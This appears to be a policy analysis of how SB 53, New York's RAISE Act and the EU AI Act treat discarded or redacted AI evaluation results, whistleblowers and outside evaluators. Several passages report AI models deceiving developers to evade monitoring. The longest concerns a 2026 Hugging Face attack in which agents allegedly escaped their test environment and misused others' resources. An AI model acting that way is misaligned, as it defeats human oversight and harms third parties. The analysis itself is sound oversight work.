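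A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules apply only to documents that the lab itself publishes to comply with the law. METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's research, so the rules probably don't cover Anthropic's redactions to the evidence in it.

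### Would re-running a test break the law?

Suppose a lab runs a biological weapons test four times, gets three alarms and then a pass, and publishes only the pass. SB 53 requires a summary of the lab's assessments and their results but doesn't define an assessment, so the lab could treat all four runs as one assessment and the pass as its result. Because the other three runs were never in the document, the lab wouldn't have to mark them as redactions or keep them for five years.

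Two other parts of the law might apply. A lab that breaks its own framework breaks SB 53, so a promise in the framework to report every run would be binding. But this also gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks. A lab can also change its framework, and could even loosen a threshold just before a model crossed it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

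SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. In the earlier example with independent runs, a model that passed after three alarms had an 86% chance of being past the threshold. A lab that knew this and reported only the pass would have a hard time defending itself. After a single alarm the chance was 8.6%, and the lab would have a much better case if an engineer had found a plausible bug.

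Legislators added this exemption late, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Protecting companies that make honest mistakes is reasonable, but the exemption may also cover people who dismiss an alarming result, because they usually do believe the result was an error. The ban is also hard to apply to statements that are literally true. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was probably accurate, so a prosecutor would struggle to win a case over it.

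The legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. A public lawsuit would probably worry a lab more than the fine would, but only the state's attorney general can bring one under this law.

### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count as an incident

Labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation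 designed to bring it out.

That exclusion makes sense, because otherwise a lab would have to report an incident whenever a sabotage test worked as intended, and might run fewer such tests. But it also means the most alarming result an alignment evaluation can produce doesn't have to be reported as an incident.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Nobody was hurt in the attack, but it was the sort of warning legislators had wanted to hear about.

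### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording, including the exemption for good faith, so a lab that published only its last run would be in about the same position in both states. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

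New York's biggest advantage may be its new regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Wiley Rein notes that the office can write rules requiring additional reports. It could perhaps use this power to make labs disclose how many times they ran each test, without a new law. Congress could still overrule the states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants one federal law in place of separate state ones.

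The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on oversight by a regulator than by the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and document the results, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand the documents. From August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

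The word "incomplete" could make this the strictest of the three laws for a lab that re-ran a test. The lab has no general duty to publish evaluation results, so it wouldn't break the act by publishing only the last run. But if the AI Office asked for every run and the lab sent only the last one, the answer would be incomplete. Officials would have to know enough to ask for every run, however.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. It could be current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose a level of access to match each of these:

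- sending the model questions, with minimal information about how it was built
- a limited view of the model's internal workings, with substantial information about it
- full access to those workings, including the ability to train the model further.

They also argue that evaluators should keep access to a model version after newer ones replace it. A lab would then find it harder to publish only its best runs, because others could repeat them. Under the code's current wording, a lab could give evaluators a few days to question the model and call that appropriate.

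### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level, and SB 53 made those promises legally binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

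The dispute shows a weakness in the law. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it can argue about what its own words require, and a watchdog that disagrees can't sue the company.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in mid-November. California accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations as well as endangering the public, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more openness from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

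The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment and were misusing other people's resources. According to the complaint, the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

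If California can prove this, it will have shown that OpenAI reassured the public about its testing despite having evidence to the contrary. However, KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, which fits a missed warning better than an ignored one or a cover-up. After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed better monitoring of its internal testing.

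The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws aren't limited to catastrophic risks, so they may be more useful against misleading safety claims than SB 53, which was written for AI. They could also encourage labs to make fewer claims, since a company can't easily be sued over a claim it didn't make. SB 53 helps counter this by requiring labs to publish at least a summary.

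*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence and then check their claims. The report adds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services.)

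SB 53 is weak on verification. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to receive and review reports, but doesn't give it power to inspect a lab or demand its test records. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but needs a reason to investigate. The Hugging Face attack provided an obvious one because there was a victim, whereas nobody outside a lab would notice a discarded test run.

### Who can report a discarded result

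Investigators will probably learn about a discarded run only if someone inside the lab tells them. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with authority to investigate it. The lab can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

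The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second standard is hard to meet with a single test result. In the earlier example, one alarm meant a 30% chance that a model was past its threshold, and a lab's lawyers would question whether that was a "specific and substantial danger".

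Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who maintains the test servers and notices that three runs are missing may not be a covered employee. SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report a suspected violation of the law. But publishing only the last run may be legal, so the engineer would have to guess how a court would rule before deciding whether it was safe to report.

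Employees who qualify have fairly strong protection. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can make the lab pay the employee's legal fees and order it to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

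Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports quarterly with directors and senior officers, except those a report accuses. This could be the most useful part of the law for ordinary disagreements about a test, because the researcher doesn't have to accuse colleagues in public and directors can't later claim they weren't told.

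SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who talks to a journalist. It doesn't protect conversations with outside evaluators either, unless the employee has some other right to speak to them. An OpenAI engineer who told Apollo about a discarded run would be relying on OpenAI's goodwill or its agreement with Apollo.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who have left a lab can often speak more freely than those who still work there, unless they have signed an agreement that restricts what they can say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Those who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said little had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

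Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the promise, except those to whom it had made the same promise.

SB 53 would now forbid a lab to use a non-disparagement agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the attorney general. It doesn't ban these agreements in general, so a lab could still ask a safety researcher to promise not to criticise it publicly. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, so it's unclear whether the law protects someone who reports a problem a year after leaving.

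### Outside evaluators and independent researchers

SB 53 gives contractors and outside evaluators much less protection, because its whistleblower rules cover only employees. METR staff at Anthropic and Apollo staff at OpenAI work inside the companies but aren't employed by them. The rule against contracts that silence covered employees doesn't apply to these evaluators, so what they may disclose depends mainly on the agreements they negotiated. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

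The EU protects a wider group. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former workers and people who work for a company's suppliers, and the AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the act. The staff of a paid evaluator would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether METR's would, since METR takes no fees from labs.

Researchers who have no agreement with a lab can test its model once it is on sale, but the lab may ban them for it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarised a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. The developers' terms of service prohibited much of this testing. A researcher who tried to bypass a model's safeguards to see whether it would help with an attack risked losing access or being sued.

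People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue those who act in good faith and report what they find, and the US Department of Justice also has safeguards for them. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a similar safe harbour for AI research.

A lab can reasonably object that it often can't tell a researcher from an attacker, since both send the same dangerous requests. It could resolve most of these cases by letting researchers register first, or by restoring their accounts once they explain themselves. But a lab that controls registration could exclude its critics, so an outside body should hear appeals.

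SB 53 allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The law also gives no protection to a researcher who broke a lab's terms of service to discover the problem. This legal risk falls mostly on the people with the least reason to soften a result, so the published evidence probably over-represents what labs and their chosen evaluators find.

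### The UK Parliament asks for METR's full report

Legislators have also asked a lab directly for withheld information. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He asked for the unredacted version by December 4, or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

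Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White gave this reason for all the redactions, without explaining any of them individually. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

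Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still show the report to a parliamentary committee in private. He also wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. Competitors wouldn't see the report, so Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak it. That is a real risk, but a lab could reduce it by letting a few members read the report in a secure room.

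White also mentions in the letter that Dario Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. To set or enforce such a limit, legislators would need to know how fast a lab was improving its models and how much of that improvement was due to AI. METR's report covers both, but the committee has only the redacted version.
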